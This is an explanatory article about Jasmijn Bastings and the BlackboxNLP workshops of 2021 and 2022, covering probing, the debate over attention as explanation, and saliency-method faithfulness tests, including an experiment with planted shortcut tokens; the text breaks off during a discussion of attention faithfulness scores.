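# Jasmijn Bastings and the BlackboxNLP workshops of 2021 and 2022

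## The workshop and Bastings's part in it

BlackboxNLP is a yearly research workshop on analysing and interpreting the neural networks used in natural language processing (NLP), the study and building of systems that handle human language. It runs alongside a large NLP conference, usually EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing). The name compares a neural network to a black box, because people can see what goes in and what comes out but can't make sense of the millions of numbers in between. Jasmijn Bastings, a researcher at Google, was one of the organisers of the fourth edition, in November 2021, and the fifth, in December 2022. BlackboxNLP (2026) was the ninth edition, held with EMNLP in Budapest.

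### Why it began, and how it grew

Older language systems worked largely with features that people had chosen, such as a word's part of speech. A neural network learns its own features from data, and nobody can read them directly. According to Belinkov and Glass's 2018 survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, much of the early analysis work aimed to find out how networks capture the linguistic concepts that older systems had used explicitly.

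Three researchers founded the workshop to bring this work together: Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University, and Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg University. Linzen (2018), in *Calls*, posted the first call for papers to a linguistics mailing list that May. Its stated motive was that neural networks had made language systems more accurate, but typically "at the cost of our understanding of the system". The call invited methods from neuroscience and computer vision, experiments with carefully chosen sentences in the style of psycholinguistics, and ways to scale up techniques from 1990s neural network research.

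The first edition took place in Brussels on 1 November 2018. It received 75 submissions, and more than 600 EMNLP attendees signed up for it, according to *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019). The preface to the proceedings (BlackboxNLP, 2018) lists 76 submissions. The programme had three keynotes, eight talks and 47 posters.

In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024), who both later helped organise the workshop, write that it "immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference". The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main NLP conferences, including one also called ACL. Saphra and Wiegreffe also quote a 2023 post in which Yonatan Belinkov, another organiser, called BlackboxNLP the largest NLP workshop "for several years now". These are insiders' judgements,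 though the 2018 sign-ups support them for the first year. The 2018 volume lists 33 archival papers (peer-reviewed papers printed in the proceedings). BlackboxNLP (2019) accepted 29 and BlackboxNLP (2020) accepted 31, and the number rose to more than 40 in 2021.

Meanwhile the subject was moving into the main conferences. ACL 2020's *The First Call for Papers is Out!* announced a separate track (a subject area with its own reviewers) for the interpretability and analysis of NLP models. The preface to the ACL 2020 proceedings lists it as one of four new tracks among 25, and explains that understanding how the best models behave becomes critical as researchers push their performance. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many people doing such work had previously struggled to find an audience. After 2020 they could choose between the workshop and a main conference, and Bastings later worked for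 both.

### The main ideas, in one sentence about a hotel

Two kinds of network might handle the sentence "The rooms in this hotel are spotless." A language model, which predicts the next word, has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The rooms in this hotel", although the nearest noun, "hotel", is singular. A sentiment classifier has to label the whole sentence as positive or negative.

Both networks turn each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer computes a new vector for the word from the vectors in the layer below. The vector for "rooms" at a given layer is its **representation** at that layer.

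**Probing** tests what a representation contains. A researcher collects the vectors for thousands of nouns, trains a small classifier to tell singular from plural, and tests it on new nouns. If it does well, the vectors carry information about number. The best paper of the 2018 workshop, by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, did this for subject-verb agreement in English. They then used the probe's mistakes to adjust the language model's internal states towards the right answer, which improved the model's own predictions. Probing can also mislead, because the probe itself may be learning the task. Alishahi and colleagues describe an experiment by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman in which probes read parts of speech quite accurately from networks with random, untrained weights.

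An **attention weight** is a number inside the network that measures how much one position draws on the representation at another. Suppose that the language model, about to choose the verb, puts a large weight on "rooms" and a small one on "hotel". One might conclude that it chose "are" because of "rooms". Researchers liked attention weights partly because the network computes them anyway and they make attractive pictures.

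A **saliency method** scores each input word by its importance to one prediction. The simplest version deletes the words one at a time and records how far the classifier's confidence drops. If confidence in "positive" falls sharply without "spotless" but barely changes without "this", "spotless" gets a high score and "this" a low one. Other versions calculate the scores from the network's internals.

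An explanation that points to "spotless" is **plausible** because it looks right to almost anyone. It is **faithful** only if it reflects what the model actually did, and an explanation can have one property without the other. If most of the training reviews containing the word "hotel" happened to be favourable, the classifier might learn to rely on that word. A faithful explanation would then point to "hotel", which would look odd, and the plausible one that points to "spotless" would be wrong.

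The founders saw this difficulty early. In some papers at the first workshop, people had judged explanations, and Alishahi and colleagues objected that a match with human reasoning does not show that the same reasoning caused the model's decision. They called agreeing on evaluation methods a major challenge for the immediate future. The second call for papers, in LINGUIST List's *Calls* (2019), listed a new topic, "How do we know that the analysis is valid?"

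**Mechanistic interpretability** is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the internal components and causal steps that produce it. For the hotel sentence, a researcher might look for the component that carries the plural from "rooms" past "hotel" to the verb, then replace that component's output with what it produces for "The room in this hotel". If "is" then becomes the more probable verb, the component affects the choice. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term, from a strict one that requires a causal claim to one that covers all interpretability research. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) describes it as "reverse engineering approaches to understanding particular properties of neural models".

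### Bastings's path to the committee

Bastings studied artificial intelligence at Utrecht, with a minor in linguistics, and then at the University of Amsterdam, where they defended their doctorate on 8 October 2020. According to their biography on the BlackboxNLP (2022) website, the thesis was on interpretable and linguistically informed deep learning for NLP. Bastings had already published on both topics. In 2017, they and colleagues published a translation system that used sentence structure. A 2019 paper with Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov, two of their supervisors, was about interpretable predictions and used on-off variables that a network can still learn by ordinary training.

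Their first paper at BlackboxNLP, a poster at the 2018 edition, was about generalisation. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) examined SCAN, a dataset in which a network reads a command such as "jump thrice and turn left twice" and writes out the matching actions. Marco Baroni had himself built SCAN with Brenden Lake, to test whether networks learn rules that they can apply to new combinations. The paper found that a network could score well on SCAN without any such rules, by working through the command more or less word by word.

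To get their evidence, the researchers weakened the networks by cutting the connections that tell a network which word it has just written. They then reversed the dataset, so that the network had to recover the command from the actions, and called the reversed set NACS. The table gives the share of fully correct answers, averaged over three runs, for one type of network with attention. In the "turn left" test, the phrase "turn left" appeared in the training data only by itself.

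| | SCAN, "turn left" test | NACS, "turn left" test |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| Weakened network | 90.8% | 16.9% |

The weaker network did better on SCAN and far worse on NACS. The intact network's SCAN scores varied a lot between runs, so how far it trailed there is uncertain, but its lead on NACS is clear. On the harder "jump" test, none of the intact networks in the paper's main results got more than 0.3% of the NACS examples right. Alishahi and colleagues grouped the paper with other studies of artificial languages, which together suggested that the recurrent networks of the time "do not generalize in the way that a human would".

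Later work supports the warning about relying on SCAN alone. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) compared how several datasets rank the same models and found surprisingly little agreement between SCAN and NACS, except on the test of longer sequences. By then, specialised methods had solved some of SCAN's tests, including the "jump" test, although *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) said these tests were still difficult for conventional networks.

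Bastings's website lists reviewing for BlackboxNLP in 2019 and 2020. Their second paper at the workshop, written with Katja Filippova, appeared in 2020. It argued for saliency methods over attention weights as explanations, and was one of six papers that the workshop chose for a talk. Bastings was an organiser the following year.

Bastings was also an area chair in the interpretability track at ACL and EMNLP in 2021 and 2022, and at NAACL, the North American conference, in 2021. An area chair oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers and recommends which to accept. Bastings won an outstanding area chair award at ACL 2023. They later co-authored MiTTenS, a dataset for finding cases where translation systems misgender people, and co-organised a 2024 workshop on gender-inclusive translation technologies.

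### The two committees

Seven people organised the 2021 edition and six the 2022 edition. The affiliations below are from the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2021) and BlackboxNLP (2022).

| Organiser | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Jasmijn Bastings | Google Amsterdam | Google Research |
| Yonatan Belinkov | Technion | Technion |
| Emmanuel Dupoux | École Normale Supérieure and INRIA | – |
| Yanai Elazar | – | Allen Institute for AI |
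| Mario Giulianelli | University of Amsterdam | – |
| Dieuwke Hupkes | Facebook AI Research | Meta AI |
| Yuval Pinter | Ben-Gurion University of the Negev | – |
| Hassan Sajjad | Qatar Computing Research Institute | – |
| Naomi Saphra | – | New York University |
| Sarah Wiegreffe | – | Allen Institute for AI |

The 2021 committee was the first without any of the founders, but Belinkov and Hupkes had been organisers since 2019, and Pinter and Sajjad since 2020. Bastings, Dupoux and Giulianelli joined in 2021. Only Bastings, Belinkov and Hupkes served in both 2021 and 2022. Reviewers commonly went on to become organisers, as Elazar, Saphra and Wiegreffe did in 2022.

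Organisers of a workshop like this write the call for papers, recruit reviewers, invite keynote speakers, schedule the day and edit the proceedings. They do not decide everything. About a hundred people reviewed papers for the 2021 edition, and according to the 2022 website, the programme committee would decide whether each paper was presented as a talk or a poster. The call in ACL's *BlackBoxNLP Workshop at EMNLP 2022* (2022) listed all six organisers and one shared email address.

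None of this shows which organiser did what. Bastings is listed first on both committees and among the editors in the official record of BlackboxNLP (2022) because the names are in alphabetical order, so the usual citation, "Bastings et al.", doesn't indicate a lead role. Google's sponsorship in 2022 doesn't indicate Bastings's role either, because Google had already sponsored the workshop in 2019, before Bastings was an organiser.

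All the organisers signed the prefaces, and much of the text was reused from earlier years. The 2021 preface opens with a paragraph that had appeared almost word for word in 2019 and 2020, and some of its phrases go back to Linzen's call of May 2018. The 2022 preface has a new opening but repeats a sentence from 2018 about "an impressive number of 76 submissions". The two editions may have drawn the same number, but it is at least as likely that somebody reused the old preface and forgot to update the figure, so it is weak evidence of the workshop's size in 2022.

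Bastings's website lists their role as an organiser in both years, but neither the website nor the front matter of the two volumes contains a statement about the workshop by Bastings alone.

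## What the 2021 and 2022 editions contained

The fourth edition took place on 11 November 2021 in Punta Cana, Dominican Republic, and online. The fifth took place on 8 December 2022 in Abu Dhabi and online. Each lasted one day and included three invited talks, a few short talks on selected papers, and poster sessions. The figures below come from the 2021 and 2022 BlackboxNLP proceedings.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
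|---|---|---|
| Submissions | not stated | 76 |
| Archival papers | 43 | 37 |
| Extended abstracts | 8 | 13 |
| Findings papers | 11 | 28 |
| Papers given as talks | 6 | 4 |
| Invited speakers | Sara Hooker, Ana Marasović, Willem Zuidema | Lena Voita, Catherine Olsson, David Bau |

The workshop itself reviewed 41 of the 43 archival papers in 2021. The other two came through ACL Rolling Review, a central service that the workshop was using for the first time. Authors can take its reviews to a conference or workshop of their choice. The 2022 edition had 37 archival papers, of which 33 were presented as posters and four as talks. The figure of 33 archival papers in the 2022 preface covers only the posters.

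Findings papers are papers that a main conference publishes but does not include in its own programme. The workshop offered their authors the chance to present a poster. These papers account for all of the workshop's growth, since without them it had 51 papers and abstracts in 2021 and 50 in 2022. If the doubtful figure of 76 submissions is right, the workshop accepted about two-thirds of them in 2022.

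In 2021, Hooker worked at Google Brain, Marasović at the Allen Institute for AI and Zuidema at the University of Amsterdam. The printed programme lists Zuidema under a different first name, Jelle, and gives no titles for the three talks. It has a virtual and a hybrid schedule, and all three speakers appear in both. The hybrid schedule opens with a best paper award, but the proceedings do not name the winner. The 2022 programme lists no award.

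According to the preface, Google's sponsorship in 2022 enabled some participants to attend. Voita, then at Facebook AI Research, spoke about how a neural translation system changes during training. One method measured how the network balances the source sentence against the part of the translation already written. The other looked only at the translations it produced at different points in training. Both showed the network concentrating first on producing text in the target language, then on translating individual words, then on word order. The agreement matters because the internal measurement alone might have been an accident of the method. Olsson and Bau spoke about mechanisms inside large models and about editing them. Neither edition had a shared task.

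### The two lists of topics

Pinter (2021), in *BlackboxNLP 2021 (at EMNLP)*, posted the final call for the fourth edition, which listed nine topics. The fifth, testing whether information "can be decoded from intermediate representations", is probing, though the call doesn't use that term. The sixth is explaining individual predictions. The last is whether an analysis is valid, a topic that had been in the calls since 2019.

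The 2022 preface lists eight topics in a different order. Explanation methods come first, with several kinds named, including saliency and free-text explanations, which give the reason for a prediction in a sentence of ordinary language. Probing, now mentioned by name, is second. The list no longer includes adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail), and it adds opinion pieces about the state of the field. "Evaluation of explanation methods" replaces the general question about validity, but the preface's introduction includes the broader measurement questions of how to formalise the desirable properties of interpretable models and how to tell whether existing models have them.

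This looks like a shift from what representations contain to whether explanations can be trusted, but later calls for papers did not keep it. The call for BlackboxNLP (2023) repeated the 2021 list almost word for word, including the question about validity, and added mechanistic interpretability as a tenth topic. The call for BlackboxNLP (2024) has the same ten. The preface to the 2023 proceedings lists probing before explanation methods only because its topics are in alphabetical order. The 2022 list is not alphabetical, so its order may reflect someone's priorities. Still, a single list from a committee that reused so much text is weak evidence about a whole field.

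### Was probing in decline?

The papers themselves are better evidence, so the table counts terms in their titles for the volumes from BlackboxNLP (2020) to BlackboxNLP (2024). A title counts under probing if it contains "probe" or "probing", even as part of a longer word, so "Probes" and "METAPROBE" count and "Probabilities" does not. The last column applies the same rule to "mechanistic" and "circuit". The counts include only papers in the printed table of contents.

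| Edition | Titles | "Probe" or "probing" | Share | "Mechanistic" or "circuit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32 | 2 | 6% | 0 |
| 2021 | 43 | 6 | 14% | 0 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 | 22% | 0 |
| 2023 | 29 | 4 | 14% | 0 |
| 2024 | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |

This measure shows no move away from probing in 2021 or 2022. The word became more common in both years and declined only afterwards. With the 41 abstracts and Findings papers from the 2022 programme included, it appears in 14 of 78 titles, or 18%, and "mechanistic" and "circuit" still appear in none. The newer vocabulary first appeared in 2023, in the titles of two extended abstracts and an invited talk by Antoine Bosselut, "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning", but not in the titles of archival papers.

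The numbers are so small that the rise in share from 2021 to 2022 could easily be chance. Three more titles in 2021 would have brought that year's share to 21%, almost level with 2022. The fall from eight titles in 2022 to one in 2024 is harder to attribute to chance.

Titles are also a crude guide to methods, because many authors use "probing" to mean any sort of testing. One of the six titles from 2021, "ProSPer: Probing Human and Neural Network Language Model Understanding", applies the word to humans as well as models, so it can't refer only to probing in the strict sense, which means training a classifier on a model's internal vectors. Other papers use strict probing without mentioning it in the title. In the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2025), "The Lookahead Limitation" relies on probing experiments to study why language models struggle to add several numbers. "PrivacyScalpel" also uses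 probing, to find the layers that hold personal information. The last column has the same weakness. Its count misses "Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking" and a study that uses causal mediation analysis, a way of measuring how much of an effect passes through one component, although both are in the 2022 volume and are closely related to the mechanistic work.

### How a probe works, and what its accuracy means

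A researcher who probes for singular and plural, as in the hotel example, keeps the language model's weights frozen, so that nothing in the model changes. The usual probe is linear. It takes the vector *h* of a noun at one layer and calculates

*w · h + b*

where *w* is a list of weights as long as *h* and *b* is a single number, and it predicts "plural" if the result is above zero. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where number is easiest to read.

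Suppose the probe labels 97% of new nouns correctly. Even if this shows that the model represents which nouns are plural, it doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose between "is" and "are". The vectors for "room" and "rooms" have to differ in some way because the words are different, and a probe may be able to detect that difference even if no later layer uses it. To learn whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the verb changes, as Giulianelli and colleagues did at the first workshop.

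Even the first half is open to doubt, since the probe is itself a learner. If "rooms" occurs often in the training data, the probe can memorise that this word is plural, and then it needs only the word's identity from *h*. This would explain how probes could read parts of speech from networks with random weights. Vectors also contain information about neighbouring words. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained classifiers to identify a word's neighbours from its vector alone, and found that the vectors held a good deal of this information. A probe could therefore predict that a word is a noun because "the" comes before it, and score well on vectors that record nearby words but contain no grammar.

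Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, such as A for "rooms" and B for "hotel", and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. They then train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict these labels. Because the labels follow no pattern, the probe can only succeed by remembering individual words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

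A small probe for grammatical number might get 97% on the real task and 60% on the control task, a difference of 37 points, while a larger one gets 98% and 95%. The larger probe is much worse evidence despite its higher score on the real task, because it could have memorised nearly everything.

Researchers still use the check. For *Holmes*, a benchmark of language models' linguistic competence, Waldis and colleagues reviewed more than 270 probing studies and built their own tests from linear probes on frozen models. They verified the results with control tasks and a second, information-theoretic method by Voita and Ivan Titov. In the call for BlackboxNLP 2026, the organisers included a special track for reproducing well-known interpretability results and encouraged authors to compare them with random baselines, on the grounds that popular methods can produce plausible-looking explanations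 even for randomly initialised networks.

Edge probing is a popular family of tests in which a probe has to label a word or phrase, or the relation between two of them. Critics had pointed out that these probes often did about as well on random networks as on trained ones. The datasets may be partly to blame. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) found biases in the test data that rewarded memorisation, and once they removed these, the trained models did clearly better than the random ones. That is a reasonable defence of probing as a way to find out what a representation contains, but it doesn't show what the model uses.

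### Testing probes on harder examples

A control task gives each word an arbitrary label that depends only on the word, so it measures how well a probe memorises words but reveals little about the probe's use of cues from the surrounding sentence, such as a "the" just before a noun. Kunz and Kuhlmann returned to this limitation at the 2021 workshop, in one of the six papers chosen for a talk.

Most probing studies split their examples at random, so the test examples resemble the training examples, and a shortcut that works on one set also works on the other. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, call this interpolation. They propose extrapolation instead, in which they score each example for hardness, train the probe on easier examples and test it on harder ones. Bastings's 2018 paper on SCAN had relied on a similar idea to test a network rather than a probe, using a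 test set that went beyond the training data in a known direction.

The difficulty is to say what "harder" means. Kunz and Kuhlmann compared three kinds of score:

- **Linguistic** scores use the structure of the sentence. One might treat a grammatical link as harder the further apart its two words are. "Rooms" and "are" in the hotel sentence would then be harder than in "The rooms are spotless".
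- **Statistical** scores use frequencies in the data. "Book" as a verb might count as hard because it is usually a noun.
- **Learning-related** scores use the behaviour of a classifier during training, for instance how long it takes to get an example right.

They tried the scores on two tasks, labelling parts of speech and labelling the grammatical relation between two words. Scores based on distance and strict statistical scores gave the clearest gaps between ordinary and harder tests. They also preferred these scores because it is easy to see what they measure and to control them. A learning-related score is harder to interpret because it depends on the classifier that produced it.

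If a probe trained on short links still labels long ones correctly, it can't have been relying on a cue that only works between neighbours, which strengthens the case that the representation encodes the relation. A drop in accuracy on this kind of extrapolation split is ambiguous. The probe may have learned a shortcut, or the model may encode long links differently from short ones, in which case a probe trained only on short links couldn't have learned the right pattern.

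In a similar talk at the 2022 edition, "Probing with Noise", Filip Klubička and John Kelleher described adding random noise to word vectors to destroy particular kinds of information, then measuring how far a probe's accuracy fell. They altered the vectors that the probe reads but not the model's own computation, so even a large fall shows only where the information is encoded.

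## From attention weights to tests of faithfulness

A probe can show what a representation contains, but people who build classifiers often want to know which words led to a particular prediction. To show this, many researchers shaded each word in the text by its attention weight. In 2019, two papers criticized this practice and a third defended part of it.

### The dispute over attention

Most of the experiments used one simple design. An encoder turns each word into a vector *h*. It is usually an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the words in order and, in these experiments, in both directions. The attention mechanism then gives each vector a weight *α*, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum

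*α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ*

The encoder mixes information from different words before attention assigns its weights. In the hotel sentence, the vector at "are" can contain information from "spotless", so a large weight on "are" might reflect the adjective next to it. For the same reason, a weight of 0.8 on "spotless" doesn't establish that the classifier chose "positive" because of that word.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains predictions, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. To check the first point, they ranked each text's words by attention and by gradients (a measure explained below) and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With LSTM encoders, the average τ was below 0.5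 on every dataset. With an encoder that doesn't mix information between words, it was between 0.50 and 0.79.

For the second point, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, which contained the phrase "what a waste of time", the model's attention seemed to fall mainly on "waste". They found another set of weights that fell mainly on "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same. Shuffling the weights at random barely changed it either. One exception was a model that detected diabetes in hospital records, where a few words are probably enough to determine the answer. Changing its weights did change the prediction.

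Working independently, Serrano and Smith (*Is Attention Interpretable?*, 2019) set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Their main models attended to whole sentences. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, the decision stayed the same whether they removed the sentence with the highest weight or a random one. That alone proves little, because several sentences may contain the same evidence. They therefore removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and did the same in order of gradient. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

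In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the swapped weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace had run a separate automatic search for new weights on each text. Perhaps no trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

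They proposed four tests:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models in which every word had the same weight. On one news dataset the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention did so little there that the dataset could not settle the question.
- **Random restarts.** They trained the same model eight times from different starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway. On the diabetes data it varied a lot for one of the two classes, which made the alternatives that Jain and Wallace had found look less remarkable.
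- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On the diabetes data this model scored 0.753 with the borrowed weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- **A trained imitator.** They trained a second LSTM to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. It succeeded, so a trained model can produce alternative weights too. But on long film reviews the imitator's weights were much worse guides for the simpler model, which scored 0.700 with them and 0.905 with the originals.

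The two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. The borrowed weights show that attention contains useful information about which words matter, but not that it explains any one prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that the successful imitators should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention, though they thought attention could still provide plausible explanations. Bastings organised the 2021 workshop with Pinter and the 2022 workshop with Wiegreffe, so the committees included people who had taken different positions in this dispute.

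The evidence from correlations later looked weaker. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention with five saliency methods on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a small Transformer (a type of network built from many layers of attention). Attention agreed poorly with the saliency methods, but on DistilBERT most of the saliency methods also agreed poorly with each other. On film reviews, the average τ between two popular ones was only 0.11. If saliency methods disagree this much, a low correlation with any one of them is weak evidence against attention. This objection applies less to Jain and Wallace's original LSTM results, because their two comparison measures agreed better with each other than with attention.

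### Bastings and Filippova's argument

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone needed attention for this purpose at all. Theirs was a position paper with no experiments, and the argument has four steps:

1. The goal in most of these papers, stated or not, is to find the words that mattered most to a prediction.
2. The user is typically a developer who wants to understand the model and perhaps improve it, rather than a member of the public.
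3. A developer needs faithfulness more than plausibility, because a model may not follow human intuition.
4. Saliency methods typically take account of the whole computation, from the input words to the output. An attention weight describes one point in the middle, where each vector may already contain information from other words.

They concluded that, for this goal and this user, there was no good argument for using attention. Attention weights take little compute to extract, but gradients require only one extra pass through the network and about one line of code.

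The third step uses a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg had set out earlier in 2020 in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argued that people can't tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful, because if they knew how the model worked they wouldn't need the explanation. They also wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, since any method held to a perfect standard will probably fail on some counterexample.

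### Three ways to score a word

Let *x* be the vectors of all the words in the input, *xᵢ* the vector of word *i*, and *f(x)* the model's score for the class in question. The gradient ∇ᵢ*f(x)* lists, for each number in *xᵢ*, the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly. To rank words, a researcher has to turn each word's list into a single number.

The **gradient norm** measures the length of the list, by taking the square root of the sum of its squares (the L2 norm):

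*‖∇ᵢf(x)‖₂*

**Gradient times input** multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the word's vector and adds up the results:

*∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ*

Gradient norm and gradient times input can give the same word very different scores. Suppose a word's vector is (4, 3) and its gradient is (3, −4). The gradient norm is 5, but gradient times input is 4 × 3 + 3 × (−4) = 0. Bastings and Filippova describe the gradient norm as measuring sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the word's vector changed, and gradient times input as measuring saliency, or how much the word that is actually there contributes to the output.

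Both have a problem when the model is very confident. If the classifier is already almost certain that the review is positive, a slight change to "spotless" may make no difference, and the gradient will be close to zero even if the word was decisive. **Integrated gradients** deals with this by starting from a baseline *b* that stands for missing information, such as vectors of zeros. It moves from the baseline to the real input in *m* equal steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the word's vector and its baseline:

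*(1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)) · (xᵢ − bᵢ)*, with *k* running from 1 to *m*

Bastings and Filippova listed several limits of saliency methods and did not recommend any one method. Some saliency methods give unintuitive results. Methods that delete words create inputs unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the model's confidence may be due to the unusual input rather than the missing word. Giving each word a score also explains a prediction only in a narrow sense, because the scores can't fully show how a complex model combined the words.

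They also accepted that attention is worth studying for its own sake, for example to find out what different parts of a Transformer do. For other users it may be a good explanation. In one study they cite, attention that researchers trained with human guidance helped people finish a task faster. They added that most of the dispute was about classifying single texts, where attention matters much less than in translation, so the findings might not carry over.

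The fourth step of the argument is the weakest. A method can trace the whole computation and still identify the wrong words, and methods that all trace the whole computation can rank the same words differently. The argument shows that saliency methods are designed to measure the right thing, but testing whether they do requires an experiment in which the right answer is known.

### Planting a shortcut

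In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues designed such an experiment. They teach a model a rule they have invented, confirm that the model uses it, and then check whether a saliency method finds the words involved. They posted the paper in November 2021, the month of Bastings's first workshop as an organiser, and published it at EMNLP in 2022.

One of their rules uses an ordered pair of made-up words, "#0" and "#1". If "#0" comes first, the label is 0, and if "#1" comes first, the label is 1. Take 0 as negative and 1 as positive, and suppose the researchers insert the pair into the hotel sentence:

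"The rooms #0 in this hotel are #1 spotless."

The label is now negative, despite the praise. They add many such examples to an ordinary dataset, making it 20% larger. They also put just one of the made-up words into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the model can't predict the label from that word alone.

Next they check that the model has learned the rule, using a test set in which the made-up words determine every label. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The first group must therefore have been using the made-up words. These models still did almost as well as before on ordinary text.

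Finally, a saliency method ranks all the words in each test sentence. Precision at *k* is the share of the *k* planted words that appear in the top *k* places, averaged over the test set. Here *k* is 2, so a method that ranks "#0" first and "spotless" second has found one of the two planted words and scores 0.5 on that sentence. A second measure is the rank of the lowest-ranked planted word, which is 9 if "#0" is first and "#1" is ninth.

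The researchers used three datasets: SST2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full film reviews) and Toxicity (comments from Wikipedia). They applied three rules to each, which gave nine datasets. In the simplest rule, one word determines the label. In the second, that word counts only if another special word is also present. The third is the ordered pair. They trained an LSTM and BERT, a Transformer already trained on large amounts of text, on these nine datasets. The table gives precision at *k* for two of the methods.

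| Dataset and rule | BERT, gradient norm | BERT, gradient times input | LSTM, gradient norm | LSTM, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, one word | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| SST2, word in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, one word | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, word in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
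| Toxicity, one word | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, word in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

On BERT, the gradient norm scored at least 0.99 on seven of the nine datasets and never fell below 0.87, while gradient times input never rose above 0.59. On the LSTM, gradient times input scored higher than the gradient norm on seven datasets, tied on one and scored lower on one. The researchers suspected that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its design lets information skip past layers, but they did not test this.

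The gradient norm did best on BERT, which fits poorly with the terms of the 2020 paper, where Bastings and Filippova had classed it as a measure of sensitivity rather than saliency. Other researchers had dismissed it because its scores are never negative, so it can't distinguish words that support a prediction from words that count against it.

Small changes to a method could greatly change its results. When the researchers averaged the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking the norm, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46, perhaps because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Integrated gradients found 71% of the planted words for the ordered pair in SST2 with one baseline but only 14% with another. Taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. Bastings and colleagues used these results to explain why a study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, which had used averaged versions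 of the methods, had found a planted word in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

Each of the test's results comes from a single training run. All the tasks were in English with two possible labels, and the models were small by today's standards. The rules were artificial and depended on particular words, so the test doesn't show how well a method would find a subtler shortcut, such as one based on sentence structure. Even a method that scores perfectly by highlighting both "#0" and "#1" does not show that their order matters.

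Still, the researchers knew which words the model used, so they could check the saliency methods against them. Jain and Wallace had to compare attention with measures that might themselves be wrong. The results support a narrower claim than the 2020 paper's: some saliency methods are highly faithful for some models, but a developer can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

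### Explanations at the two workshops

Attention remained a subject at the workshop. In *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, Amini and Kosseim (2022) used Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitator to score how faithful attention is, from 0 to 1. They called the score AtteFa. They trained the imitator to match another model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. They then put the differences in predictions and in attention on the same scale, and divided the first by the second. A score near 0 means that the imitator's predictions stayed almost the same even though its attention was very different.

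They first used artificial texts made up of the word "something" repeated many times and some words with a clear sentiment. When each text had only one sentiment word, a model that reads each word in isolation scored 0.82, but an LSTM scored only 0.03. When every word carried sentiment, both scored almost zero because the words were interchangeable. On six real datasets, the LSTM averaged between 0.01 and 0.12 and the simpler model between 0.19 and 0.44.

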